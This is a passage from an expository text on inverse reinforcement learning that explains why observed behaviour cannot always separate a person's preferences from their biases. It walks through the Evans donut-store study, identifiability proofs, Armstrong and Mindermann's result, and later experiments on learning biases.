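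A language model can also generate the candidates. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model lists preferences that a person choosing a restaurant might have and estimates how likely each preference would make each action. A program then applies Bayes' rule to those estimates. In the paper's first study, the method's inferences about preferences were sensible. A language model might generate better candidates than random sampling, but any explanation it leaves out still gets no probability.

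### The cafe and the donut store

In 2016, Evans and colleagues tested joint inference on short stories about people looking for somewhere to eat. The map is a small grid of streets with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two identical donut stores. One is close to the starting point and the other is near the direct route to the cafe.

In one episode, Alice takes the shortest route towards the cafe, then turns off at the second donut store and eats there. This makes little sense whatever she prefers. If she wanted a donut, the first store was closer, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. In another episode, Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that keeps her away from the second donut store.

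Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting now but less good for the person afterwards. Evans and colleagues first assumed that Alice knows which places are open. Their program found that her path could be explained either by very random choices or by naive planning, in which she doesn't foresee that the donuts will tempt her when she gets close.

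If Alice is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist the donuts on the way. To see how narrow this range can be, suppose the first donut store is 5 steps from the start and the cafe is 10, and that when Alice reaches the turning, the second store is 1 step away and the cafe is 4. For simplicity, each place has a single utility, D for the donuts and V for the cafe. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, she sets out for the cafe if V/11 is greater than D/6, and turns off if D/2 is greater than V/5. V must therefore be between about 1.8 and 2.5 times D. The path limits the ratio of V to D without determining either value, and only a joint posterior can represent that.

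Beth's detour jointly constrains the value of the cafe and the strength of her discounting. If she cared little for the cafe, she would have gone straight to the nearer donut store. If she cared for it enormously and discounted only mildly, she could have taken the direct route past the second store without risk of stopping there. Her path is most probable when she values the cafe enough to go there but discounts strongly enough that the second store would tempt her on the way.

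Evans and colleagues then allowed for false beliefs. If the Noodle Shop is closed and Beth may not know it, she might have headed there, found it shut, and settled for the cafe. In the joint posterior, a strong belief that the shop is open goes with a high utility for noodles. If she believes it is closed, her path gives no evidence about how much she likes noodles, because she would not have gone there however much she liked them.

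A talk about the study gives the example of someone who promises to comment on a friend's paper, due in 8 days, then puts it off every day and never does it. Doing the work lowers the person's utility by 1, and the friend's benefit then adds R for each day that remains. An unbiased person would do the work promptly if R were above about one sixth, and otherwise would not promise, since an unkept promise carries a small daily penalty. A program that assumes an unbiased planner therefore has to infer from a promise without work that R is low and that the person acts very randomly. When Evans and colleagues allowed for possible hyperbolic discounting, the program still inferred a low R, but a higher one than before, because a naive planner can care about the friend and keep expecting to start tomorrow.

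The clearest difference from ordinary IRL comes from three episodes in which the same person eats twice at a donut store and once at the cafe, taking Beth's long way round to reach the cafe. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that they prefer donuts and treats the cafe visit as a random slip, which makes its predictions of what they will do next very uncertain. Evans and colleagues' full model gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that they prefer the cafe, because someone who wanted donuts would have no reason to go out of their way to avoid them, while the two donut meals could be failures of willpower.

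That is only slightly better than even odds. It also depends on the prior, and rises if the prior gives a lower probability to the person acting at random. The more important result is that the program favoured the less frequent choice at all, since counting meals would have favoured the donuts by two to one.

### Checking the inferences against human judges

Alice and Beth are invented, so they have no true preferences to compare with the program's answers. Evans and colleagues instead ran three experiments in which they asked people to interpret the same episodes, because they assumed people are good at judging each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations.

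The first had 120 participants in two groups, one for Alice's path and one for Beth's. Participants first saw two episodes that suggested a preference for the cafe, and they knew that the walker had accurate knowledge of the restaurants. They then rated how plausible four explanations of the new path were, from 1 to 3. Evans and colleagues had taken these from the most common explanations that people wrote in a pilot study. Participants rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation of Alice's path, and avoiding temptation as the most plausible explanation of Beth's. They found it less plausible that the walker wanted a change, liked long walks or simply preferred donuts. This shows that people readily explain such paths by temptation, but the earlier episodes had already suggested a preference for the cafe, and temptation was one of the explanations they were given.

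In the second experiment, unlike the first, participants saw no earlier episodes and did not know whether the walker's beliefs were accurate. In their own words, 31 people explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's. The two donut stores could now differ in quality, and the Noodle Shop was closed. Evans and colleagues sorted the answers into four categories that matched settings of their model, such as "doesn't know that the nearer donut store is open" or "prefers the second donut store to the first". Few answers fell outside these categories. For each path, the top three categories were the same for the participants and the model.

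This time, false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation. The program scores an explanation by averaging over all the utilities Alice might have. Temptation explains her path only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, while a false belief explains it over a much wider range and so scores higher. The people may have had other reasons for their ranking. Their agreement with the program is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because agreeing on the top three of four explanations only means agreeing on which comes last.

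In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes with two donut meals and one cafe meal, and said which the person preferred. The cafe got 54% of the answers. Evans and colleagues compare this with the program's 0.59, but 54% is the share of people who chose the cafe, while 0.59 is the probability the program assigned to the person preferring it. If all 50 people had thought the cafe 59% likely and named the likelier option, all of them would have named the cafe. The sample is also too small to rule out an even split. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 percentage points, which is wide enough to include one, and the usual 95% margin for 50 yes-or-no answers is about 14 points. The result is still some evidence against the idea that people assume a person prefers whatever they choose most often, since about half of the participants named the cafe, where the person ate only once.

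Agreement with human judges is good evidence that the model captures how people ordinarily explain each other's behaviour, and it suggests that the assistant's conclusions would make sense to the person it is helping. But it cannot show that the conclusions are true, because the judges and the program could make the same mistake. If a real Alice turned off because her feet hurt, a program that attributed this to temptation would agree with most of the judges and still be wrong about what she wanted. The judges' skill at inferring what someone wants for lunch also might not carry over to managing the stock of three products, where few people have much practice in inferring someone else's goals.

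Evans and colleagues saw the problem and listed two priorities for later work, more realistic tasks and an alternative to human judgement. One alternative is to give real people a known goal and check whether the program infers it, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did with five people in 2020. This works for a goal an experimenter can assign, such as reaching a particular object, but it is much harder to assign someone a taste for vegetarian food or a weakness for donuts.

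## Why actions alone cannot separate what a person wants from how they err

Some explanations of a person's behaviour predict exactly the same actions, so an assistant could never learn which one is true from watching alone. This happens even when the person has no biases. Most of the ambiguities are harmless in that case, but some become harmful when the assistant tries to correct a bias.

### Ambiguities that remain for a perfect planner

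Multiplying every reward by 10 does not change which policy is best. Adding 5 to every reward does not change it either, if the task has a fixed number of steps.

A less obvious change moves rewards around in time. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and replace the reward r with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is known as potential shaping. The person receives an extra reward of γΦ on entering a state and loses Φ on leaving it one step later, which is worth the same after discounting. Over the whole task these gains and losses cancel, except for an amount that depends only on where the person started (as long as Φ is zero where the task ends). Suppose one tourist enjoys every metre of climbing and dislikes every metre of descent equally, while an otherwise identical tourist minds neither. If their trips start and end at the same hotel and they don't discount,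 the two will choose the same route.

Behaviour also reveals only an action's average reward over its possible outcomes. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. A person who gets 1 from either outcome will act the same as a person who gets 101 from X and −99 from Y. If an outcome never happens, any reward for it fits the behaviour. Similarly, an assistant that sees only the start of a task learns little about what the person wants in situations that have not come up yet.

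*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this list is complete for softmax choice with a known β. Two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when potential shaping and moving reward between possible outcomes can turn one into the other. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar proved a similar result in 2002 for models used in economics. The assistant learns less from a person who always takes the best action than from one who sometimes slips, because it can tell which action the first person thinks is best but not by how much.

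None of this matters if the assistant uses the inferred reward function in the environment where it watched the person, because all the reward functions that fit a softmax policy rank every possible policy in the same order. But Skalse and Abate also proved that this is no longer guaranteed if the probabilities or the discount factor change at all. Suppose the probability of X in the example above rises slightly, to 51%. The action is still worth 1 to the first person but is now worth 3 to the second. If the second person's rewards had been 10,001 and −9,999, it would now be worth 201 to them.

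Correcting a bias can involve such a change. An optimist chooses actions using inflated probabilities, but the assistant plans with the real ones. A short-sighted person plans with a low discount factor, and the assistant uses a higher one. In both cases, the person's actions narrow down the reward function only enough to plan as the person does. However, these results apply when the reward function can take any form, so an assistant that has only a few reward parameters to infer may avoid the problem.

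Hyperbolic discounting makes this problem worse. In a separate paper, Skalse and Abate proved that a hyperbolic discounter's actions generally don't reveal enough about the reward function to identify the right policy. It isn't even clear what the right policy is. In their example, a naive planner buys a gym membership because the workouts seem worth the effort in advance, but once at the gym, they would rather go home. An assistant that takes over at that point has to decide which judgement to follow, and the person's actions support both.

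### Careless, or with little at stake?

The softmax formula contains only the product of β and an action's value, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability the same. A careless person with a lot at stake therefore acts exactly like a careful person with little at stake. This ambiguity is harmless on its own because, as Skalse and Abate show, an assistant that assumes the wrong β infers the reward function at the wrong scale, which doesn't change the ranking of policies.

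It can do harm when the assistant has to choose between a biased explanation and an unbiased one. When the baker could order only 110, 120 or 130 loaves, her assistant assumed that β was 0.5 whether she was an optimist (explanation A) or a realist who hates to miss a sale (explanation B). Suppose instead that β is 0.25 under B, which is the same as keeping it at 0.5 and halving both of her costs. The probability that she orders 110 under B is then 0.19 instead of 0.08. If she does order 110, the probability of A rises from 50% to only about 54%, instead of 72%. An order of 130, which used to raise the probability of A, now lowers it to 46%.

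The two explanations still differ slightly, so the assistant could tell them apart after enough evenings. With β = 0.5 under both, it would need roughly 30 evenings to become 95% sure of the right one. With β = 0.25 under B, it would need more than 500. If the assistant doesn't know β, it has to infer that from the same evenings.

The slips may also not be mistakes at all. Rawat and Rust explain that economists use the same softmax probabilities to describe people who never err. In these models, the person chooses the best action given something the analyst doesn't see, so the choices look random only to the analyst. If the baker orders 110 because she has heard that roadworks will keep customers away, an assistant that treats the order as a slip ignores that information. Both interpretations assign every action the same probability, but the assistant has a reason to act differently from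 her only if the slips are mistakes.

### The baker's exact tie

If the baker makes no slips, the assistant cannot tell the two explanations apart, even in principle. Her order is 100 + 20(θ + z), where θ is her optimism and z reflects the cost l of a missed sale. The sum θ + z is 1 under both A and B, so she orders 120 in either case.

Observing her orders at different levels of demand doesn't separate the two explanations. If demand has mean m and standard deviation s, she orders m + s(θ + z). On a Saturday with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 50, she orders 250 under both explanations. On a quiet Monday with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, she orders 70 under both. Many other combinations of θ and z with the same sum fit too. For example, she could be an extreme optimist with θ = 2 who minds a leftover loaf about five times as much as a missed sale.

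The difference matters once the assistant places the order. If she is an optimist (A) and the assistant orders 120, her costs average 23.3 a day when they could have been 16.0. If she is a realist who hates to miss a sale (B) and the assistant orders 100, her costs average 50.3 a day when they could have been 30.5.

This tie depends on her optimism growing with the spread of demand. If an optimist always overestimated sales by 20 loaves, she would order 220 on the Saturday, while a realist would order 250. An assistant that could assume this would learn in one day whether she is an optimist or a realist, but it could not check the assumption from her orders alone.

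A model can fit a person's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what they want. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action some probability is exactly what softmax choice would produce for some reward function. So if the reward function is flexible enough, a model that assumes no biases can fit a biased person's behaviour perfectly, even if the reward function it infers is not the person's own.

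### What unlimited data would leave open

In a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a version of the problem without practical limits. The assistant has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy version and considered it wide open.

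A perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to imitate them. To do better than the person, the machine also needs to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and the usual way of improving a model, making its predictions more accurate, does not identify them. Christiano writes that the model of errors "isn't an afterthought", because it determines which parts of the person's behaviour to keep. He also doubts that a person is a rational planner with some noise added. He suggests that if the human brain optimises anything, it is most likely reproductive success, which an assistant should not pursue on someone's behalf.

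He accepts that the method can work in narrow tasks where people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. Driving from one place to another might qualify, but designing a city or running a company probably wouldn't. De Peuter and Kaski's stock-keeping and day-trip tasks look more like driving. But a narrow task is not enough by itself, because the baker's problem is narrower than any of these and still contains an exact tie.

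Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) formalized this worry in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They too assume that the assistant knows the person's whole policy π, so it has nothing more to learn by watching. The assistant tries to split π into a planner p and a reward function R. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner turns R into π. The planner can be any rule, whereas θ usually covers only a few kinds of bias.

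Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. For example, if the baker orders 120 loaves out of pure habit, l could be anything.

They then ask how badly an assistant could do if it knew nothing about the reward function R, and apply a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines with corrupted reward signals. For any policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

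Take the reward function with the largest gap in value between its best and worst policies, and call the gap M. If the assistant's policy is closer in value to the worst policy than to the best, its regret is at least M/2. If it is closer to the best, reversing the sign of every reward swaps the best and worst policies, so the regret under the reversed rewards is again at least M/2. This theorem bounds regret in the worst case but does not establish how likely that case is.

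### Why a preference for simple explanations may not help

Scientists also face endless theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them both, called their Kolmogorov complexity. They then construct three absurd pairs with short programs, as well as a mirror image of the true pair. Here is each of them for the baker who always orders 120 loaves:

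| Planner | Reward function | What it means for the baker | What the assistant would order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and orders 120 anyway | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for following π, 0 otherwise | All she wants is to order 120 | 120 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following π, 0 otherwise | She hates ordering 120 and always does what she hates | Anything but 120 |
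| The true planner, reversed | The true reward function with its sign reversed | She likes waste and missed sales but plans against her own wishes | As wasteful an order as possible |

The first three pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. A program that produces any compatible pair needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to produce π, so the shortest program for π is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair. Each of the three absurd pairs needs only the program for π and a few extra instructions.

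The fourth pair, (−p, −R), reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward. Here −p is the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair fits the behaviour perfectly and is about as simple as the true one. An assistant that acted on this pair would maximise −R, doing the person as much harm as it could.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a more believable example of opposite goals producing the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he is betting as if he has it. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that he probably doesn't have those cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he does. In practice we would look at how she behaves at other times, but they point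 out that this relies on assumptions we already hold about people.

The proofs for all four pairs require a programming language that can briefly express steps such as "apply the planner" or "reverse the sign". Most ordinary languages seem able to do this, but someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the true pair. For this reason, Armstrong and Mindermann call the general claims about human policies semi-formal.

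Finally, they conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the simplest one, and they support this with informal arguments. A true account of someone's biases must be very detailed. In one experiment on anchoring, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account must also specify what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about this with each other and sometimes with themselves. Nobody has found a simple rule for extracting someone's goals from their behaviour, despite thousands of years of thought about human rationality.

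These arguments show that the true pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the policy. A person's behaviour is complex too, and the shortest way to describe it might be to describe what they want and how they plan. Any program for the absurd pairs would then have to contain the true pair, and would be slightly longer. The argument may also prove too much, because similar reasoning would imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people conclude. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and someone could replace the laws with a single law that everything happens exactly as it did.

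One answer is that the true pair contains information the policy lacks, namely how far each decision falls short of what the person wanted. Unless there is a short way to calculate this from the policy, the true pair must be longer. Nobody has found such a calculation, but that is weak evidence that none exists.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes identical predictions. No data could change the relative probability of the two, but this wouldn't matter in practice because either theory could be used to make predictions. For an assistant, it matters a great deal which of two reward functions is right, even if both predict the same behaviour, because the assistant acts on the reward function once it takes over the task.

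The sign-reversed pair is the stronger part of the case because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. However, the proof shows only that this pair is close in length to the true pair. Under the standard preference for short programs, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a sign-reversed pair that was ten bits longer than the true one would start out about 1,000 times less probable. That difference would come entirely from the choice of programming language, and watching the person could never change it.

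An actual assistant doesn't consider every possible program. If θ can represent only optimism and pessimism, the assistant won't consider a baker who plans against her own wishes, but only because the designer left that possibility out. Armstrong and Mindermann call such choices "normative assumptions". They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

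### Biases that look like a different world

The ambiguity can also arise with an ordinary planner. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a person who repeatedly chooses among several options, each with its own unknown chance of success. The person uses Thompson sampling, which means keeping a probability distribution over each option's chance of success, drawing a value at random from each distribution and picking the option with the highest draw. The person then uses the outcome to update the distribution by Bayes' rule. The assistant sees which options the person picks but not whether they succeed.

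Now suppose the person misperceives some of the results. They register a success as a success with probability u, and mistake a failure for a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then appears to succeed with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, for example, options that succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time appear to succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that this person's choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased person whose options really succeed at the second set of rates, if both start with the same beliefs. If the two have registered the same results so far, they hold the same beliefs, and one is as likely as the other to pick any given option. The next result they register then has the same probabilities for both, and the same argument applies to every later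 round.

The assistant's probability that the person is biased therefore never changes. The bias can even reverse the person's preferences. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, an option that succeeds 20% of the time appears to succeed 70% of the time, while one that succeeds 60% of the time appears to succeed only 50%. The person then favours the worse option and acts just like someone for whom it is better.

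In simulations with up to 800 choices per person, two machine-learning classifiers and the best possible decision rule were no better than guessing at telling biased simulated people from unbiased ones, with an accuracy of 0.500 ± 0.003. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, scored between 0.488 and 0.507 with up to 400 choices. These results confirm that the simulation matches the theorem, but they aren't separate evidence about real people.

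The tie holds only while the assistant doesn't know how often the options succeed. In the same simulations, an observer who also saw the results could tell the two kinds of person apart. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant knows how the task responds to each action, so it could often escape this ambiguity. But if a "success" means the person enjoyed a meal, the assistant cannot look up the true rate. The success rates are then part of what the person wants, and by the theorem, the choices cannot separate them from the bias.

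### When an intervention helps

Biechy and colleagues also study confirmation bias. A person with this bias recognizes every success, but the more they expected to succeed, the more likely they are to mistake a failure for a success. They can get permanently stuck on a poor option, because each misread failure makes them more confident in it. In one simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 people got stuck on an option that succeeded 50% of the time, even though the best option succeeded 80% of the time.

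An assistant can expose confirmation bias by deliberately making an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person switches to something else, while a person with a strong confirmation bias carries on as before. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the person is already confident enough in the option, a limited number of forced failures can distinguish the two types with as small a risk of error as the assistant chooses. By their formula, 260 rounds are enough to keep that risk at or below 10%.

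In simulations, the test needed far fewer rounds and reached 95% accuracy. It took 16 rounds when the assistant could also force the person to keep choosing the option, and 27 when it could only make the option fail whenever the person chose it. The second version imposed fewer failures on an unbiased person, 9.6 on average instead of 16.1, but it was less reliable when the bias was weaker. In one such setting, it had not separated the two types after 600 rounds, while the version with forced choices needed about 24.

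The same test can be useless against a bias that doesn't depend on beliefs. Suppose the person sometimes misses a success but never mistakes a failure for one (v = 0). A forced failure then looks like a failure to both the biased and the unbiased person, so they respond identically and no schedule of forced failures can separate them. If v is greater than 0, the biased person mistakes some forced failures for successes and the two respond differently, but Biechy and colleagues don't calculate how quickly an assistant could use this difference. They also leave open whether an assistant could detect confirmation bias just by watching, since their impossibility theorem covers only the bias that doesn't depend on beliefs.

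They don't propose using this test on real users as it stands. They think systems should never fabricate results, and even 16 failures in a row would frustrate people or drive them away. They call for studies with consenting volunteers and suggest using real counter-evidence instead of invented failures. In any case, the assistant in "IRL + automation" only watches until the handover, so it can't intervene.

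Watching many people in the same environment might also help, but only if something limits how much environments can differ from person to person. Their combined choices might then reveal what the environment is like, which would make most of the biased people recognisable without any intervention. Without such a limit, a whole population of biased people can look exactly like a population of unbiased people living in different environments.

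## The assumptions that make the separation possible

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an assistant that assumes nothing about how people err can explain their behaviour with any reward function. Every working method therefore assumes something about the person or the task. Each assumption rules out some of the possible explanations but is false of some people.

### A short list of possible errors

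Most methods assume that the person's errors come from a short list. De Peuter and Kaski's simulated stock manager, for example, can be optimistic or pessimistic about demand but has no other bias. This assumption excludes absurd explanations, such as that a baker plans against her own wishes. The exact form of the listed errors determines whether observations are enough to tell the remaining explanations apart.

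Both explanations fit the baker's orders equally well because her optimism is a multiple of the spread of demand. Suppose instead that she overestimates demand by a fixed number of loaves, e. On a day when demand has mean m and standard deviation s, she then orders m + e + s × z, where z still reflects the cost l of a missed sale. Her orders on two days with different spreads are enough to find e and z. On an ordinary day (mean 100, standard deviation 20) she orders 120, so e + 20z = 20. On a Saturday (mean 200, standard deviation 50) she orders 235, so e + 50z = 35. Solving these equations gives z = 0.5 and e = 10. She overestimates demand by ten loaves, and she minds a missed sale 2.2 times as much as a leftover loaf. After the handover, the assistant should order 110 loaves on ordinary days and 225 on Saturdays.

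This works only if the assistant is right about the form of her error. If her optimism grows with the spread, the fixed-error model will still fit her orders perfectly, with e = 0. The assistant will conclude that she has no bias, and observing her for more days will never give it a reason to doubt that.

The assistant can tell the explanations apart, whatever form her error takes, if the cost of a missed sale changes by a known amount. For example, a new contract might charge her an extra 1 for every missed sale. If she is an optimist with l = 1, a missed sale now costs her 2, and she raises her order from 120 to about 129. If she is a realist with l = 5.3, it now costs her 6.3, and she raises her order only to about 122. Her order rises more when l is smaller, so the assistant can infer l from the size of the rise and then attribute whatever l doesn't explain in her order to optimism. The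 assistant has to assume that the contract leaves her optimism unchanged and that she cares about the charge only as money. If she also hates being fined, she will raise her order by more, and the assistant will overestimate her optimism.

When nothing in the task determines how the total is divided between θ and z, the prior determines it. Suppose the assistant initially treats θ and z as independent and normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for θ and 0.5 for z, because it expects people's errors to be small. The most probable combination that adds up to 1 is then θ = 0.2 and z = 0.8, and an assistant that acts on it will order 116. If the two standard deviations are swapped, the most probable combination is θ = 0.8 and z = 0.2, and the assistant will order 104. Her orders don't affect this division, however many the assistant sees.

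People also make errors that are not on the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An assistant that can explain the delay only by impulsiveness might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

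### A known task

De Peuter and Kaski give their assistant the effects of each action and the probability of each outcome. This rules out explanations in which the person is unbiased but those effects or probabilities are different, such as the ones Biechy and colleagues constructed.

The assumption is reasonable for a warehouse with good records, but people often know things about their own task that the assistant doesn't. The baker may have heard that a school is about to open across the street. If the assistant is still working from last year's sales, it will mistake her better forecast for optimism and wrongly correct it.

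### One planner for many tasks

Comparing the baker's orders on two days reveals her bias only if she makes the same error on both. Shah and colleagues make this a general assumption, that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. The absurd explanations rely partly on planners that can do anything at all in each new situation. If a single planner has to explain what someone does in many tasks with different goals, most of these planners fail. (The method also has to favour simple planners, because a complicated one could treat every task as a special case.)

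Shah and colleagues call this a very strong assumption. They think people probably have different biases in different tasks, because people learn separate rules of thumb for each one. This is their judgement, which they didn't measure, but it is plausible, since a baker who is optimistic about bread may, for example, be pessimistic about wedding cakes.

The sign-reversed explanation, in which a person plans against their own wishes, fits their behaviour in every task, so assuming that the planner never changes does not rule it out. We can rule it out by assuming that people are close to optimal, because the reversed planner is as far from optimal as possible. People often are close to optimal at familiar tasks, but an assistant can help most where they are not. In the baker's exact tie, an assistant that makes this assumption will choose the explanation with the smallest error, θ = 0, so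 it will decide that she is a realist and never correct her.

Knowing the reward in some of the tasks also rules out the reversed explanation. Suppose the baker also supplies a hotel, where demand is the same as in her shop, and the contract charges her 1 for each leftover loaf and 1 for each missing one. Then l = 1 and z = 0, so if she orders 120 loaves, θ must be 1. The assistant can use the same θ for her shop and work out l from her orders there. Reddy and colleagues used this idea to estimate Lunar Lander players' beliefs from landings with known targets.

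The assistant in "IRL + automation" has no such tasks to learn from. A stated reward may also leave out part of what the person wants. If the baker hopes the hotel will renew her contract, she will mind a missing loaf more than the contract's terms imply.

### Learning the biases from data

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested whether these assumptions could replace the list of biases. Their planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates the repeated use of the Bellman equation but which learns the details from training. It takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Training can adjust the network until its policies match the person's if the rewards are known, or adjust the rewards if the network is fixed.

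Algorithm 1 uses tasks with known rewards. It trains the network on 7,000 of them, then freezes it and infers the rewards in 1,000 other tasks. Algorithm 2 has no known rewards and assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner in 7,000 simulated tasks and uses it to guess the rewards behind 8,000 observed policies. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit those policies better. The assumption enters only through this starting point, because nothing else in the training favors near-optimal planners.

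Each task was a random maze of 14 by 14 squares, in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. A move sometimes sent the walker sideways. Six of the twelve simulated people made no random slips: an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, one who was overconfident that the most likely outcome would happen, and one who was underconfident about it. The other six planned in the same ways but made softmax choices. To score a method, Shah and colleagues planned optimally for the rewards it had inferred and measured the result as a percentage of the highest reward possible.

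For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either an optimal planner or a softmax planner, then inferred rewards without adapting the network to the person. They also tried replacing the network with an exact planner, slightly smoothed so that they could train the rewards through it. The table shows each method's average score for each group of simulated people.

| Method | Six people without slips | Six people with slips | All twelve |
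|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal person | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes softmax choice | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, assumes an optimal person | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

Both learning algorithms did better on average than either fixed assumption, but much of this advantage came from not having to specify in advance whether the person made random slips. For people without slips, assuming they were optimal worked as well as learning their biases. Shah and colleagues suggest that a method can score well in these mazes by finding the best square, where even a biased person usually ends up. For people with slips, assuming softmax choice did almost as well as Algorithm 2, and only Algorithm 1, with its 7,000 known rewards, did clearly better.

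The network was also an imperfect planner. For the optimal simulated person, the exact planner scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 88.5% for Algorithm 2. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy hurts performance far more than learning the biases helps it. Their scores support this only for simulated people without slips. For the others, the exact planner did much worse than both algorithms because its assumptions about the person were wrong. The natural comparison would be with an exact planner that assumes softmax choice, but they report no score for one.

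Algorithm 2's average score fell to 2.6% without its near-optimal starting point, and a variant that adjusted the network and the rewards in turn scored −3.9%. But Algorithm 2 predicted behaviour better without that starting point. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of the optimal person's moves, up from 64% with the near-optimal start. The exact planner, which had inferred that person's rewards best, predicted only 26%. Several moves are often equally good, which lowers all three prediction rates. An assistant that chose the method with the best predictions would have picked the version of Algorithm 2 that inferred useless rewards.

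All of this was done in simulation, with thousands of complete policies to learn from. Shah and colleagues expected assistants to need a compromise between listing the biases and learning them from scratch. Kim and colleagues' 2026 study of pedestrians and drivers used one such compromise, fixing the form of the planner and learning only how many steps ahead people look.

### Random slips of a known form

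Some of the lowest scores in the experiment came from a wrong assumption about slips. The network that assumed an optimal person scored 8.5% when the simulated person made softmax choices but had no other bias. A method that doesn't allow for slips has to treat each one as something the person wanted.

If the assistant knows the form of a person's slips, it can use them as evidence, because how often the person picks the worse option indicates how much worse they think it is. The estimate depends on the assumed form. Under softmax choice, a person who picks an option 95% of the time prefers it three times as strongly as one who picks it 73% of the time. If the slips followed a normal distribution, the ratio would be about 2.7.

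Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out that choice data cannot test the assumed form of the link between values and choices in the general models they study, because some set of values will reproduce the choices whatever form the analyst picks. The softmax form is wrong for people whose mistakes depend on how hard the right answer is to see, as in Jacob and colleagues' mazes.

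It is also false of people who are still learning, because their early choices reflect poor information as well as slips. This matters for an assistant that watches only the start of a task, when the person may have had the least practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem mathematically. A learner acts repeatedly and sees the reward each time, while an observer sees only the actions and tries to work out the rewards. In the paper's example, a user of a film service tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers.

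The first assumption is only that the learner does well in the long run, meaning the average reward it loses per step shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which action is best. It can guess that the learner's latest action is the best one, and if rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total loss will exceed the learner's by at most 1. But it cannot generally learn anything else. If the learner picks the same film every evening, that film may be the only one they like, or they may like all films equally, and no method can distinguish these cases.

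Abdel Sadek and colleagues get further by assuming that the learner makes softmax choices based on estimates that gradually approach the true rewards. The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action and works backwards through the softmax formula:

estimated reward of a = (1/β) × [log(share of a) − average of log(share) over all actions]

The method fixes the average reward at 0, since choices cannot reveal it. The early, ill-informed choices matter less as the number of choices grows, so the average error shrinks. The method requires a known β, and the learner must have tried every action at least once. If the learner rarely takes some action, the estimates can be very inaccurate.

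The proof also requires a lot of data. With two actions, 30 observations and 90% confidence, the bound allows the observed share of an action to be wrong by up to 0.69, before counting the learner's own errors. The actual error would usually be much smaller, but the proof guarantees almost nothing for an assistant that sees 30 actions. It does not cover people with systematic biases either, because it assumes that the learner's estimates eventually become correct.

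### How economists identify present bias

Economists have studied a version of the baker's problem in which the bias is impatience. They usually model it with a simpler formula than hyperbolic discounting, in which a person values a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … at

r₀ + θ × (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

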